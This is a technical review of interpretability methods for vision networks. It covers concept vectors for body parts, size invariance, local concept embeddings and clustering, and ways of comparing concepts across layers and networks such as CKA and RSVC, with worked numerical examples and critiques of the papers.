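The masks make it more likely that "hand" will be close to "arm". In Continental's *MS COCO*, a user guide to the mask code, each body part is a set of keypoints, such as two eyes and a nose for a face. MS COCO marks an arm at the shoulder, elbow and wrist. If the arm mask connects all three, as it must to cover the forearm, it contains the entire circle for "hand". The arm model should then mark every pixel that the hand model should mark. The same applies to legs and ankles.

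This overlap only partly determines the vectors. The circle at the wrist covers only about a tenth of the arm's mask, and the hand model must exclude the rest of the arm. But map positions are coarse, and each depends on a larger area of the image than it covers, so the activations at a wrist also contain information about the forearm. The vectors for "hand" and "arm" could therefore be close even in a network that encodes nothing specific to hands.

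Adjacency explains the results for "eye" less well. Eyes are close to the shoulders, where the arm mask begins, while a standing person's wrists are far from their ankles. If adjacency alone determined the similarities, "eye" should be more similar to "arm" than "hand" is to "foot", but Schwalbe found that the limbs were more similar to each other. Co-occurrence has a similar problem, because portraits and half-length pictures often show eyes and arms but no feet.

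However, differences in embedding quality could explain it. A poorly trained concept model may learn little more than to tell people from the background, so its vector will be similar to those of other poor models. A good model also learns what distinguishes its concept from others. "Eye" had by far the highest score in Mask R-CNN, which could explain why its vector was the most distinct. Cosines were also lower in layers where the scores were higher, which fits this explanation. Schwalbe suggests the concept models score better in later layers because the concepts are easier to distinguish there.

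Additional concepts could help separate these explanations. Handbags often touch hands but have a different meaning, so if "hand" were closer to "handbag" than to "foot", adjacency or co-occurrence would be the better explanation. A dog's leg has a related meaning but seldom touches a human leg, so if "leg" were close to "dog's leg" in a test on pictures with only a person or only a dog, the cause would more likely be appearance or meaning. Testing for the backpack error would also require a concept model for "backpack", since comparing body parts with each other cannot reveal it.

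### Estimating a person's size

A pedestrian detector that encodes legs well only when people are nearby might detect more distant people too late. MS COCO does not record distances, so Schwalbe used a person's full height in the image as a proxy for distance.

Many people in the photographs are partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the picture, so she estimated their height from whatever distances between keypoints were available. For arms and legs, she used equations from archaeology, which give a person's height h from the length l of a single bone as h = s · l + c. She based the other equations on drawing guides and school material about body proportions, or estimated them by hand.

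Suppose, for illustration, that body height h and shinbone length l are related by h = 2.4 · l + 0.6, in metres. Schwalbe assumed a standard height of 1.7 m, which gives a shinbone of about 0.46 m. If the shinbone measures 55 pixels in the image, a metre corresponds to 120 pixels and the whole body to 204 pixels, or 0.51 of the height of a 400-pixel image.

When several estimates were available, Schwalbe kept the largest, because a limb that points towards the camera looks shorter than it is. She reports, based on a manual inspection, that the estimates were accurate to within 10%. She also warns that they are too high for children, whose proportions differ from the assumed standard, and too low when every visible limb is foreshortened.

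She divided people into four categories by their height relative to the image.

| Category | Relative height | Height in a 400-pixel image |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.20 to 0.38 | 80 to 152 pixels |
| Middle | 0.38 to 0.71 | 152 to 284 pixels |
| Close | 0.71 to 1.33 | 284 to 532 pixels |
| Very close | 1.33 to 2.5 | 532 to 1,000 pixels |

The method gave an estimate for about 46% of the people in the data set. Schwalbe used only the far, middle and close categories, which contained at least 10,000 training examples and 300 test examples of each body part.

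### Why set IoU changes with size

In the first size test, Schwalbe trained each concept model on people of all sizes and tested it on one size category at a time. If the network encoded distant legs poorly, the leg model should do worse on them.

As explained earlier, small objects have a lower set IoU even if the concept model is equally precise. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 produces 14 × 14 maps, so each position corresponds to a block of 16 × 16 pixels in the image. Suppose the concept model for "hand" marks the whole block at exactly the right position for two people. With a radius of 2.5% of each person's height, the scores would be as follows.

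| | Far person | Close person |
|---|---|---|
| Height in the image | 60 pixels | 200 pixels |
| Diameter of the wrist circle | 3 pixels | 10 pixels |
| Area of the circle | 7 pixels | 79 pixels |
| IoU with a 256-pixel block | 0.03 | 0.31 |

The model located both wrists equally well, but the score for the far person is only one-eleventh as high. Real predictions are less blocky because the method interpolates between positions, but low resolution still makes small masks harder to match.

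Schwalbe saw no evidence of bias because the differences between size categories were no larger than she expected from this effect. However, she did not calculate how large the effect should be. If geometry alone can change the score by a factor of ten, it can also hide a real weakness with distant people. One could estimate the effect by reducing the correct masks to the resolution of the map, enlarging them again and calculating their set IoU with the originals. This would give a reference score for each size category.

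### Separate concept models for each size

A second test avoids this problem. Schwalbe also trained separate concept models for AlexNet and VGG16 on far, middle and close people, then compared each with the general model on test images of the same size category. Both models are scored on the same masks at the same resolution, so the effect of size on set IoU largely cancels out. If the network encoded near and far legs differently, one might expect the size-specific models to do better.

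The size-specific models had no clear advantage, and some did worse than the general model. A lack of training data is unlikely to be the main reason, since each category had more than 10,000 examples and a linear model for VGG16 has at most 512 weights plus a constant. Schwalbe concludes that the network must share at least part of its encoding between sizes.

Equal scores do not prove that the network encodes both sizes the same way. Suppose filter 1 responds only to close legs and filter 2 only to far ones. The size-specific vectors are then (1, 0) and (0, 1). A general model with the vector (1, 1) can detect both, so it may score as well as the size-specific models even though the network encodes the two sizes separately.

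The vectors themselves provide better evidence. In the best-performing layers, each size-specific vector had a cosine above 0.7 with the general vector, and the vector for "far" differed the most. If each of the three sizes had its own filter, the cosine would be 0.58, so a value just above 0.7 rules out a complete separation into three equal parts. It does not rule out a fairly large difference between sizes, since (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the two-filter example have a cosine of 0.71.

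Comparing the size-specific vectors directly is more informative, because vectors that relied on separate filters would have a cosine of zero. In her dissertation, Schwalbe reports that the vectors for far and close people were consistently the least similar, but their cosine was still high. This supports a largely shared encoding that changes somewhat with distance.

She also tried to reconstruct the general vector as a weighted sum of the three size-specific ones. The best reconstructions had a cosine of no more than 0.95 with the original, or an angle of at least 18 degrees. Schwalbe suggests that the general model may capture more information because it is trained on more varied examples, including some that the size categories leave out, such as people whose height she could not estimate. She adds that random differences between training runs could also contribute. Comparing two general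 models trained on separate halves of the data would show how much these differences matter.

One could also train a concept model for size and check whether its vector is at right angles to the one for "leg". If so, moving an activation along the size vector would not change the leg score. Schwalbe chose a method without a second concept model, because a badly trained size vector could appear unrelated to "leg" even if the network's encoding of legs changed with size.

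### How far the size result reaches

Schwalbe concludes that the networks' representations of body parts are mostly invariant to size. The comparison of vectors supports this for AlexNet and VGG16, if "mostly" allows for some change between far and close people. For Mask R-CNN, the only detector of the three, the published evidence comes from the first test, in which the effect of size on set IoU could hide a bias.

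A shared vector also does not guarantee that a detector works equally well at every distance. Small legs could produce activations in the same direction as large ones but too weak to reach the concept model's threshold or to have enough influence on later layers. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so it would not reveal this.

The categories also exclude the people who are hardest to detect. MS COCO has no keypoints for very small people, and Schwalbe discarded anyone whose estimated height was less than a fifth of the image. In the images for Mask R-CNN, that limit is 80 pixels, so the experiment provides no evidence about a pedestrian 50 pixels tall.

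## Many vectors for one concept: local concept embeddings

As the previous section showed, a concept model with the vector (1, 1) can detect both near and far legs even if the layer encodes them with separate filters. A single vector cannot show whether a concept is split this way, whether some of its images are exceptions, or whether part of it overlaps with another concept, as vans might overlap with small buses.

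Sometimes no single vector can represent a concept. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that recognises tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose a layer places tigers near (1, 1), zebras near (−1, −1), lions near (1, −1) and cows near (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one of these animals from the other three, but none can separate the tigers and zebras from the lions and cows. A linear concept model therefore cannot detect the concept "striped". The paper instead uses a classifier with a curved boundary and represents the concept by the region inside it. This region can contain several clusters, but the classifier does not identify them.

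In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN Feature Spaces*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade keep the linear model but train a separate one for each image. They call the resulting vectors local concept embeddings. Training on small random groups of images would not be enough. If 10 of 100 car pictures show distant cars, a random group of ten has less than a one in a million chance of containing seven or more of those, so the other cars would nearly always dominate the vector.

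### Training a vector on one image

The method keeps most of the *Net2Vec* procedure, including one weight per filter, but drops the activation thresholds and trains on one image at a time. The weights start at zero, and training adjusts them 50 times, comparing the predicted mask with the correct one at a resolution of 100 × 100. The method then stores the weights as a vector and repeats the process for the next image.

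The loss is the intersection loss from the traffic-sign experiment, weighted according to how much of that one image the concept fills. (As printed, the formula gives a better mask a higher value, so the code presumably reverses the sign.)

The starting weights matter here too. In one layer of the object detector DETR, 96.6% of the vectors failed completely (an IoU of zero) when every weight started at one, compared with 1.2% when they started at zero. Some layers remained difficult even when the weights started at zero. In the first block of the image classifier SWIN, 96.7% of the vectors failed.

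A local vector also depends on the rest of its image. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, explain that a *Net2Vec* vector separates any instance of a concept from any background, while a local vector separates the instances in one image from the background in that image. Filters that respond to fur may be enough to separate a cat from the sofa it is on, but if a dog is sitting next to the cat, the vector needs filters that distinguish the two animals. Two local vectors for "cat" can therefore differ because the cats differ or because their surroundings do.

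### From vectors to clusters

Mikriukov and colleagues analyse the vectors in two ways. One is hierarchical clustering, which starts with each vector as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the least variance. This produces a tree that must then be cut into a manageable number of clusters. For mixed sets of concepts, they work down from the top and stop splitting a branch when more than 80% of its vectors belong to one concept, or when it contains less than 5% of all the vectors.

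The other method first reduces each vector to two coordinates with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together. It then fits a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the points as a sum of bell-shaped clouds. The method selects the number of clouds, from 1 to 40, using a statistical criterion that balances closeness of fit against complexity. The clouds are easy to plot, but UMAP distorts distances, so gaps and overlaps in the plot may not exist in the original space.

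In the paper, both methods use L2 distance, which is a questionable choice for these vectors. The concept model has no bias term, so (2, 1) and (4, 2) mark the same pixels, yet the distance between them is 2.24. Some of the differences between local vectors may therefore come from how long each vector had become after 50 training steps. Mikriukov and colleagues mention that cosine distance may also work well.

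Like *Net2Vec*, the method needs a mask for every image, but it also runs a separate optimisation for each one. Its total training time grows at the same rate as that of *Net2Vec*, because both methods process every image a fixed number of times. Hierarchical clustering adds computation that grows with the square of the number of vectors. The 3,212 vectors in the main experiment form about 5.2 million pairs.

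### Measures of separation and overlap

Suppose a layer has two filters and we have trained local vectors on four images of buses and four of trucks.

| Vehicles | Label | Local vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Minibuses | bus | (4, 4), (5, 5) |
| Coaches | bus | (11, −3), (12, −2) |
| Vans | truck | (4, 5), (5, 4) |
| Semi-trailers | truck | (−3, 11), (−2, 12) |

The mean vectors are (8, 1) for "bus" and (1, 8) for "truck". The minibuses and vans are mixed together, but comparing only the mean vectors would suggest that the layer distinguishes the two concepts well, since the means have a cosine similarity of only 0.25 and are 9.9 apart. The mean for "bus" also describes every bus poorly, since all four bus vectors are exactly 5 away from it.

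The paper defines several measures that use the whole set of vectors.

**Absolute separation** is the smallest distance between a vector of the concept and a vector of any other concept, divided by the mean distance between the concept's own vectors. For "bus", the smallest distance to a truck vector is 1 and the mean distance between bus vectors is 7.1, so the separation is 0.14.

**Pairwise separation** also starts from the smallest distance between two concepts, but divides it by the largest distance between any two vectors in the combined set. Here that is 1 / 19.8 = 0.05.

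**Overlap** of concept B with concept A is the share of A's vectors that are closer to some vector of B than to any other vector of A:

overlap(A, B) = (1 / |A|) · Σ δ(x, B),

where the sum runs over the vectors x in A, and δ is 1 if x has its nearest neighbour in B and 0 otherwise. Both minibuses are 1 away from a van and 1.41 from each other, so the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. The measure can give a different value when one swaps the concepts, although it does not in this example.

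**Purity** is the share of vectors that belong to the most common concept in their cluster:

purity = (1 / |V|) · Σ max |Q ∩ V_C|,

where V is the set of all vectors, V_C contains those of concept C, the sum runs over the clusters Q, and the maximum is taken over the concepts. If the clusters are the coaches, the semi-trailers, and the minibuses together with the vans, purity is (2 + 2 + 2) / 8 = 0.75. Splitting every vector into its own cluster would raise it to 1, so purity values are comparable only for similar numbers of clusters.

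**Cumulative distance**, the sum of the distances from one vector to all the others of its concept, identifies outliers. All four buses have a sum of 21.3, so none stands out, even though they form two groups.

Both separation measures depend on a single closest pair of vectors. If annotators labelled one vehicle as both a car and a truck, its two vectors are nearly identical and the separation drops to almost zero. Overlap is less sensitive to such errors because each vector counts equally. But it depends on the number of images, since a concept with many vectors is more likely to have one near any given point.

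### Six networks compared with single-vector methods

Mikriukov and colleagues tested four image classifiers and two object detectors. The classifiers MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet and the detector YOLOv5 are convolutional networks. The classifiers ViT and SWIN and the detector DETR are transformers, which process an image as a set of patches and compute, for each patch, how much to take from the others. The researchers put these patches back in their original grid so that they could treat them like map positions.

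The main data set has 3,212 masks of 19 concepts (people, vehicles and animals) from MS COCO. The researchers also used 2,147 masks from Pascal VOC, another photograph collection, and 165 pictures of capybaras, which none of the networks had seen in training.

The table gives each network's average IoU on MS COCO in the layer that the paper analyzes most. "Cluster mean" is the average of the local vectors in the best-matching cluster, and "overall mean" is the average of all local vectors for the concept.

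| Network | Local vector | Cluster mean | *Net2Vec* | Overall mean | Single filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| EfficientNet | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| DETR | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| ViT | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| SWIN | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

(The paper calls its score set IoU, but the formula covers one image at a time, so these values are not comparable with the pooled scores in earlier sections.)

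The first column is weak evidence about what a layer encodes, because each local vector was scored on the image that produced it. ViT usually divides an image into 196 patches with 768 numbers each, so a linear model can generally separate even a random group of patches from the rest, as with the sixty pictures in the first section. A linear model can therefore overfit here, although Mikriukov and colleagues argue that it is too simple to do so.

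The cluster means also have an advantage over *Net2Vec* because each image is matched with the best of several vectors, but *Net2Vec* still did clearly better in ViT and SWIN. The paper's summary that cluster means are comparable to or slightly better than *Net2Vec* fits the convolutional networks more closely. In EfficientNet, ViT and SWIN, the single *Net2Vec* vector scored within 0.01 of the local vectors on their own images. One vector can therefore be enough to detect a concept, even if it does not describe how the concept varies.

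A better test is whether vectors from different images of the same concept resemble each other. For each local vector, the researchers ranked all the others by distance and calculated the mean average precision, a ranking score from 0 to 1, for the five nearest. It was 0.73 in DETR but only 0.31 in a middle layer of MobileNetV3. In DETR, it was 0.92 for people, 0.71 for animals and 0.68 for vehicles. The vectors carry information about the concept, but noise can change them considerably. When the researchers turned 1% of an image's pixels black or white, the average correlation between the old and new vectors in the same DETR layer was 0.40.

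Purity in each network's best layer ranged from 0.30 for MobileNetV3 to 0.61 for SWIN on MS COCO. On Pascal VOC, which has simpler scenes, the range was 0.38 to 0.72. The number of clusters varied little between networks, from about 17 to 21 on MS COCO and from about 24 to 28 on Pascal VOC. Mikriukov and colleagues take the consistency between the two data sets as a sign that the clustering is robust. But the stopping rule keeps splitting mixed clusters until they are small enough, so it would produce similar numbers of clusters even if the networks organised the concepts very differently.

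### Near cars, broad trucks and odd images

When the researchers clustered only the vectors for "car", they found near, middle-distance and distant cars in both detectors, but only near and middle-distance cars in the four classifiers. They suggest that the classifiers lack a group for distant cars because they were trained on images dominated by one object and have coarse maps in deeper layers.

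They chose by hand where to cut the tree, so the number of groups is partly their decision. The groups may also reflect the surroundings, since a distant car usually appears with a long stretch of road, while a near one may fill the picture. Vectors for "person" formed groups for tennis, baseball, skiing and surfing, which suggests that the setting has a strong influence. These results are therefore compatible with Schwalbe's finding, from vectors trained on many backgrounds, that near and far body parts largely share an encoding.

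The pairs with low separation in all six networks were mostly unsurprising: cars, trucks and buses; buses and trains; cats and dogs. The absolute separation of "truck" was between 0.04 and 0.12, while that of "zebra" was between 0.36 and 0.78. Inspecting the mixed clusters revealed two causes. Annotators had given some vehicles two labels, and "truck" covers everything from vans and pickups to semi-trailers. Neither is necessarily a fault of the network, so low separation is better treated as a reason to look at the images than as proof that the network confuses the concepts.

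The outliers, the images with the largest cumulative distances, were useful in the same way. They included a capybara whose mask contained only its outline, a person with only a hand visible, and cats in blurred pictures. Mikriukov and colleagues expect networks to fail more often on such images, but leave the comparison with actual prediction errors to future work.

### Networks trained without labels

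*Local Concept Embeddings in the Context of Self-Supervised Learning*, presented by Paulke, Hansen and colleagues in April 2026 at ESANN, a conference on neural networks, applied the method to networks that learn from unlabelled images. The researchers trained the same kind of network on three tasks, using street photographs from the Cityscapes collection. As a denoising autoencoder, the network removes artificial noise from a picture. In Barlow Twins, it learns to produce similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture. In relative patch location, it predicts where in a 3 × 3 grid a piece of the picture belongs.

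The researchers trained local vectors for road, building, vegetation, car and person on the deepest layer of each network and, for comparison, on an untrained network. Their separability ratio is the mean distance between concepts divided by the mean distance within a concept. They also used each pretrained network for segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, and measured the mean IoU over the classes.

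| | Untrained | Patch location | Barlow Twins | Denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability ratio | 2.52 | 2.88 | 2.95 | 5.35 |
| Clustering error rate | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Segmentation, mean IoU | not reported | 0.349 | 0.421 | 0.457 |

The denoising network separated all five concepts perfectly and also segmented best. Paulke and colleagues report a strong correlation between concept separation and segmentation performance, but with only three trained networks, the two rankings would agree by chance one time in six. The separability ratio also hardly distinguishes two of the trained networks from the untrained one, although the clustering error rate does.

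None of the networks showed distinct sub-types, not even for cars. This may be because a street scene often contains cars at several distances and the mask for "car" covers all of them, so near and distant cars contribute to the same vector. The researchers also reduced the masks to the resolution of the deepest layer, where small cars can disappear. Training one vector per car would avoid mixing near and distant cars, but Mikriukov and colleagues point out that it requires a separate mask for every car and a way to keep the other cars in the picture from counting as background.

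## Comparing concepts between layers and between networks

The cosine similarities in the earlier sections compare vectors from the same layer of the same network. An engineer choosing between two pedestrian detectors may also want to know whether both encode "leg" and whether they encode it similarly, but cannot determine this from the cosine similarity between the two "leg" vectors.

### Why cosine similarity fails here

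Cosine similarity compares two vectors coordinate by coordinate. This makes sense within a layer, because the first coordinate always belongs to the same filter. But filter 1 in one network has no particular relation to filter 1 in another, even if both networks have the same architecture and training images, because the random starting weights influence what each filter responds to. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) describes this as the lack of a natural correspondence between hidden neurons in different networks. If one layer has 64 filters and the other has 256, the dot product is undefined.

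The wheel example from the first section shows the problem. Suppose network B produces the same activations as network A, but rotated by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The concept vector for "wheel" rotates with them, from (2, 1) to (−1, 2).

| Patch | Activation in A | Activation in B | Dot product with "wheel" in A | Dot product with "wheel" in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | (3, 2) | (−2, 3) | 8 | 8 |
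| Wheel | (4, 1) | (−1, 4) | 9 | 9 |
| Wheel | (3, 3) | (−3, 3) | 9 | 9 |
| No wheel | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| No wheel | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| No wheel | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |

Both networks encode wheels equally well and, as in the rotation test described earlier, can make identical predictions. Yet their wheel vectors have a cosine of 0, as if they were unrelated, and a rotation by 180 degrees would make the cosine −1. These rotations are impossible if activations cannot be negative, but two filters can still swap places. The wheel vector in B would then be (1, 2), with a cosine of 0.8, although only the order of the filters has changed.

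Two layers of one network have the same problem. (In networks where each block adds its result to the output of the previous block, the axes of neighbouring layers do partly match.)

The last two columns of the table are identical because they contain responses to the same images, and these responses do not depend on the axes. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) gives the general rule that vector measures such as cosine similarity work within one activation space, but concepts from different layers or networks must first be projected into a common space, such as the input image or the output. The methods below all compare responses to the same images but differ in which responses they use.

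### Centred kernel alignment

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two layers without requiring a choice of concepts. The linear version of CKA has three steps.

1. Run the same n images through both networks. Write the activations of one layer as a table X, with a row for each image and a column for each coordinate, and those of the other layer as a table Y. Subtract the mean of each column.
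2. For each layer, calculate the dot product between the activations of every pair of images. This gives two n × n tables, which have the same size even if the layers do not.
3. Treat each n × n table as one long vector and calculate the cosine similarity between the two.

The same value results from the formula

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score ranges from 0 to 1. Rotating a layer does not change any dot product between images, so networks A and B above have a CKA of 1. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same number does not change the score either.

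Kornblith and colleagues deliberately let the measure change under some reversible linear transformations, such as stretching one axis more than another. They prove that a measure unaffected by any reversible linear transformation gives the same score to all layers with at least as many coordinates as there are images, provided that no image's activation is a weighted sum of the others. Such a measure would be useless for comparing wide layers on small image sets.

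One test of CKA used ten networks with the same architecture, trained from different random starting weights. For each layer in one network, the most similar layer in each of the others should be the one at the same position. Linear CKA found the right layer in 99.3% of cases and linear regression in 45.4%. No variant of canonical correlation analysis, an older method that looks for maximally correlated directions, found it in more than 15.1%.

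CKA gives only one number for each pair of layers, so it cannot show which concepts they share. Suppose a layer has one filter for stripes and one for wheels, and four images show all four combinations. After centring, the activations are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). If a second layer encodes only stripes, with activations 1, 1, −1 and −1, the CKA is 16 / (5.66 × 4) = 0.71. The CKA is also 0.71 if the second layer encodes only wheels.

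CKA also gives more weight to whatever varies most. If the stripes filter in the first layer varies three times as much as the wheels filter, CKA rises to 0.99 for the layer that encodes only stripes, even though that layer does not encode wheels at all, and falls to 0.11 for the layer that encodes only wheels.

Real networks also share mainly the directions with the most variation. Kornblith and colleagues compared the layer just before the output in two networks trained on ten classes of image. The layer had 64 dimensions, but the networks shared about ten.

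### Matching concepts in three object detectors

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) compared layers concept by concept in *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*. They examined three detectors with different architectures, YOLOv5, SSD and Faster R-CNN, all trained on MS COCO. They used photographs of people from MS COCO and portraits from CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities' faces.

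Their unsupervised strategy does not require labels. It applies non-negative matrix factorisation to the activations of a layer, which finds a small number of vectors such that every activation is approximately a weighted sum of them, without negative numbers in the vectors or the weights. Each vector is a candidate concept, and its weights at the different map positions form a heat map for each image. The researchers rescaled the heat maps to values between 0 and 1, enlarged them to a common size, and turned them into masks with a cut-off of 0.25. The similarity of concept i in one layer and concept j in the other is the mean IoU of their masks over N test images:

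UCS(i, j) = (1 / N) · Σ IoU(Mᵢ, Mⱼ).

On CelebA, the method extracted five concepts per layer from 100 pictures and compared them on another 100. In the best-matching layers, the researchers could name all five concepts and pair them between the detectors. The table gives each pair's similarity in percent.

| Concept | YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | YOLOv5 and SSD | SSD and Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
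| Background | 81.8 | 60.9 | 62.7 |
| Neck | 73.2 | 50.7 | 48.1 |
| Upper face | 64.8 | 68.7 | 53.3 |
| Hair | 52.4 | 49.4 | 48.3 |
| Lower face | 49.1 | 65.6 | 38.9 |

The overlap between unmatched concepts is the baseline for these scores. Two unrelated masks that each cover half of every image have an expected IoU of about 33%, because they share a quarter of the image and together cover three quarters. Between SSD and Faster R-CNN, some unmatched concepts overlap as much as matched ones. For example, "lower face" in Faster R-CNN has a similarity of 38.9% with "lower face" in SSD but 40.8% with "neck". The one-to-one correspondence the paper reports is therefore clear between YOLOv5 and each of the other detectors, but less clear between SSD and Faster R-CNN.

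Raising the cut-off from 0.25 to 0.75 lowered the similarity between YOLOv5 and SSD from 68.7% to 40.3% for "upper face" and from 60.9% to 6.4% for "background". The researchers take a small decline as a sign that a concept is robust. However, a higher cut-off also shrinks the masks, which can lower the IoU by itself, as in the size tests for body parts.

The match was worse in other layers. One concept from an earlier SSD layer was at most 5.7% similar to any concept in the YOLOv5 layer it was compared with. On the more varied MS COCO pictures, the researchers extracted ten concepts per layer. They found "legs", "head" and "background" in all three detectors, but other concepts had no clear meaning or no counterpart. They recommend using images that resemble one another, such as portraits, for this strategy. This makes matches easier to find, but the result then applies only to concepts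 in that kind of image.

### Comparing how two layers rank images

The supervised strategy in the same paper starts from concepts that a person has chosen. For each concept, Mikriukov and colleagues trained a vector in each layer, as in TCAV but with one weight per filter. They then calculated the cosine similarity between this vector and the activation of every test image in that layer, averaged over the map. Because the vector and the activations belong to the same layer, the cosine is meaningful here. It produces a list of numbers for each layer, and the correlation between two lists shows how similarly the layers respond:

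SFSS(u, v) = (1 / M) · Σ correlation(cosines in layer u, cosines in layer v),

where the sum runs over the M concepts.

For example, if four images have cosines of 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2 with "head" in one layer and 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 in the other, the correlation is 0.99. The second layer's values are all lower, but they rise and fall with the first layer's.

The researchers made their own training images by cutting out patches showing legs, heads and torsos and pasting between one and five of them onto random noise. For CelebA, they used patches of hair, upper face, lower face and neck. All the patches came from concepts that the unsupervised method had found in YOLOv5, so the comparison could not reveal concepts that only SSD or Faster R-CNN encodes.

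Layers at a similar relative depth had the most similar responses. A layer halfway through SSD tended to match one halfway through YOLOv5, although YOLOv5 has more than twice as many convolutional layers. Faster R-CNN was an exception because two separate groups of its layers, one near the beginning and one in the middle, resembled the same layers in the other detectors. Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that about ten evenly spaced layers are enough to compare two networks. Similarity was also higher for parts of the face than for parts of the body. The paper presents these results as heat maps without numerical scores, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

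A high correlation for "head" may not be specific to heads. When a person fills most of the picture, the activations may move towards "head", "torso" and "legs" at once. The lists for different concepts would then also correlate, but the score includes only matching concepts. Correlating "head" in one detector with "legs" in the other would provide a baseline. Averaging over concepts can also hide one badly matched concept among several good ones, which is a weakness of CKA too. Reporting each concept's correlation separately would avoid this.

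### Predicting one network's concepts from another's activations

Both strategies look for a matching vector in the second network. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) instead tests whether the second network's activations can be used to predict how strongly the first network's concept is present. Its method, RSVC, compares two networks one class at a time.

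1. **Collect patches.** Take the images that either network assigns to the class, including those it assigns wrongly. Cut each into 16 patches and enlarge the patches to the networks' input size.
2. **Extract concepts.** Factorise each network's activations as A ≈ UW. The ten rows of W are concept vectors, and each row of U contains the amounts of the ten concepts in one patch. If a patch of a blue jay has 3 units of "tail" and 1 unit of "sky", its activation is approximately three times the tail vector plus the sky vector.
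3. **Predict.** Train a linear regression that predicts the concept amounts in network 1 from the activations of network 2. A penalty on the size of the weights sets many of them to zero, so each prediction relies on few neurons.
4. **Score.** On images that the regression has not seen, calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual amounts. A score of 1 means that the activations of network 2 fully determine the concept up to scale, and a score near 0 means that the regression found nothing useful.

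The regression in step 3 minimises

(1 / n) · Σ (A₂w − u₁)² + λ‖w‖₁,

where u₁ contains the amounts of one concept from network 1, A₂ contains the activations of network 2, w contains the weights, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values, and λ = 0.1 sets the strength of the penalty.

Comparing extracted concepts directly can understate the similarity between two networks when one combines features that the other separates. Predicting concepts from activations avoids this problem. Suppose network 1 has one concept that combines a dog's ears and snout, while network 2 has a separate concept for each. If ears and snouts vary independently and with equal variance, the combined concept has a correlation of only 0.71 with each separate concept, but a regression can add the two and predict it perfectly. Kondapaneni and colleagues found that direct correlations between concepts were usually lower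 than the regression scores, so they treat the correlations as a noisy lower bound and use them when speed matters, such as when comparing many pairs of layers.

The score can differ between the two directions because network 2 may contain everything needed to predict the concepts of network 1 and also encode concepts that network 1 lacks.

### A planted difference

To check whether RSVC finds a known difference, the researchers trained two networks on photographs of North American birds and added a small pink square to some of the pictures. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of one duck species, the common eider, so it was a useful clue to the species. For the second, it appeared on half the pictures of every species, so it didn't help tell them apart. In the test, every picture of an eider had a square.

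The first network had a concept that responded strongly to the square. The second network's activations predicted this concept with a correlation of about 0.0, but predicted two other eider concepts, the bird's black-and-white pattern and the water, very well. RSVC therefore detected the planted difference without reporting false differences in these other concepts. Detecting the difference depended on cutting the images into patches, because only some patches of each eider image contained the square. Every whole image would have contained it, so its effect could not have been separated from that of the bird.

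This is good evidence, but it comes from an easy case. A pink square always looks the same and has nothing in common with feathers or water, whereas most differences between real networks are less distinct.

### Differences between real networks

The main experiments compare four pairs of networks in the last layer before the output. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks of different depths, and ViT-S and ViT-L are a small and a large transformer. DINO and MAE are transformers with the same architecture but different pretraining on unlabelled images. The researchers then trained both further on the bird photographs. Most concepts had a similarity above 0.6. The average similarity was 0.80 for DINO and MAE, compared with 0.89 for two versions of DINO that differed only in the random seed of the further training.

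A score of 0.89 is a useful reference because even nearly identical training does not produce a score of 1. But both versions started from the same pretrained weights, so networks trained independently from scratch might be less similar. Even a network's own activations do not predict its concepts perfectly, because the factorisation in step 2 is approximate.

Some concepts with low similarity mattered for the network's decision. For the class "barbell", ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. The regression from ViT-S overestimated this concept in pictures of weight plates and underestimated it in pictures of people and hands. Kondapaneni and colleagues infer that ViT-S does not encode this concept. ViT-S also had a concept for strawberries among other fruit, which the regression from ResNet-50 could not reproduce.

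As in the digit experiment, a low score does not prove that a concept is absent. A stronger penalty in the regression lowers the scores, and extracting 20 concepts instead of 10 disproportionately increased the number of dissimilar concepts. The number of concepts that appear unique to a network therefore depends partly on these settings.

### Do unmatched concepts change the output?

A concept can be unique to a network and still have no effect on its predictions. Kondapaneni and colleagues tested for such an effect by replacing the amounts of a single concept in network 1 with amounts predicted from network 2. They then reconstructed the activations and passed them through network 1's final layer. For comparison, they did the same with amounts predicted from network 1's own activations.

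Poorer predictions from network 2 changed the reconstructed activations more, as expected. For important concepts, they also changed the class probabilities more and the predicted class more often, but for unimportant concepts they had no visible effect on the probabilities. The paper shows these trends in scatter plots but does not give effect sizes in the text.

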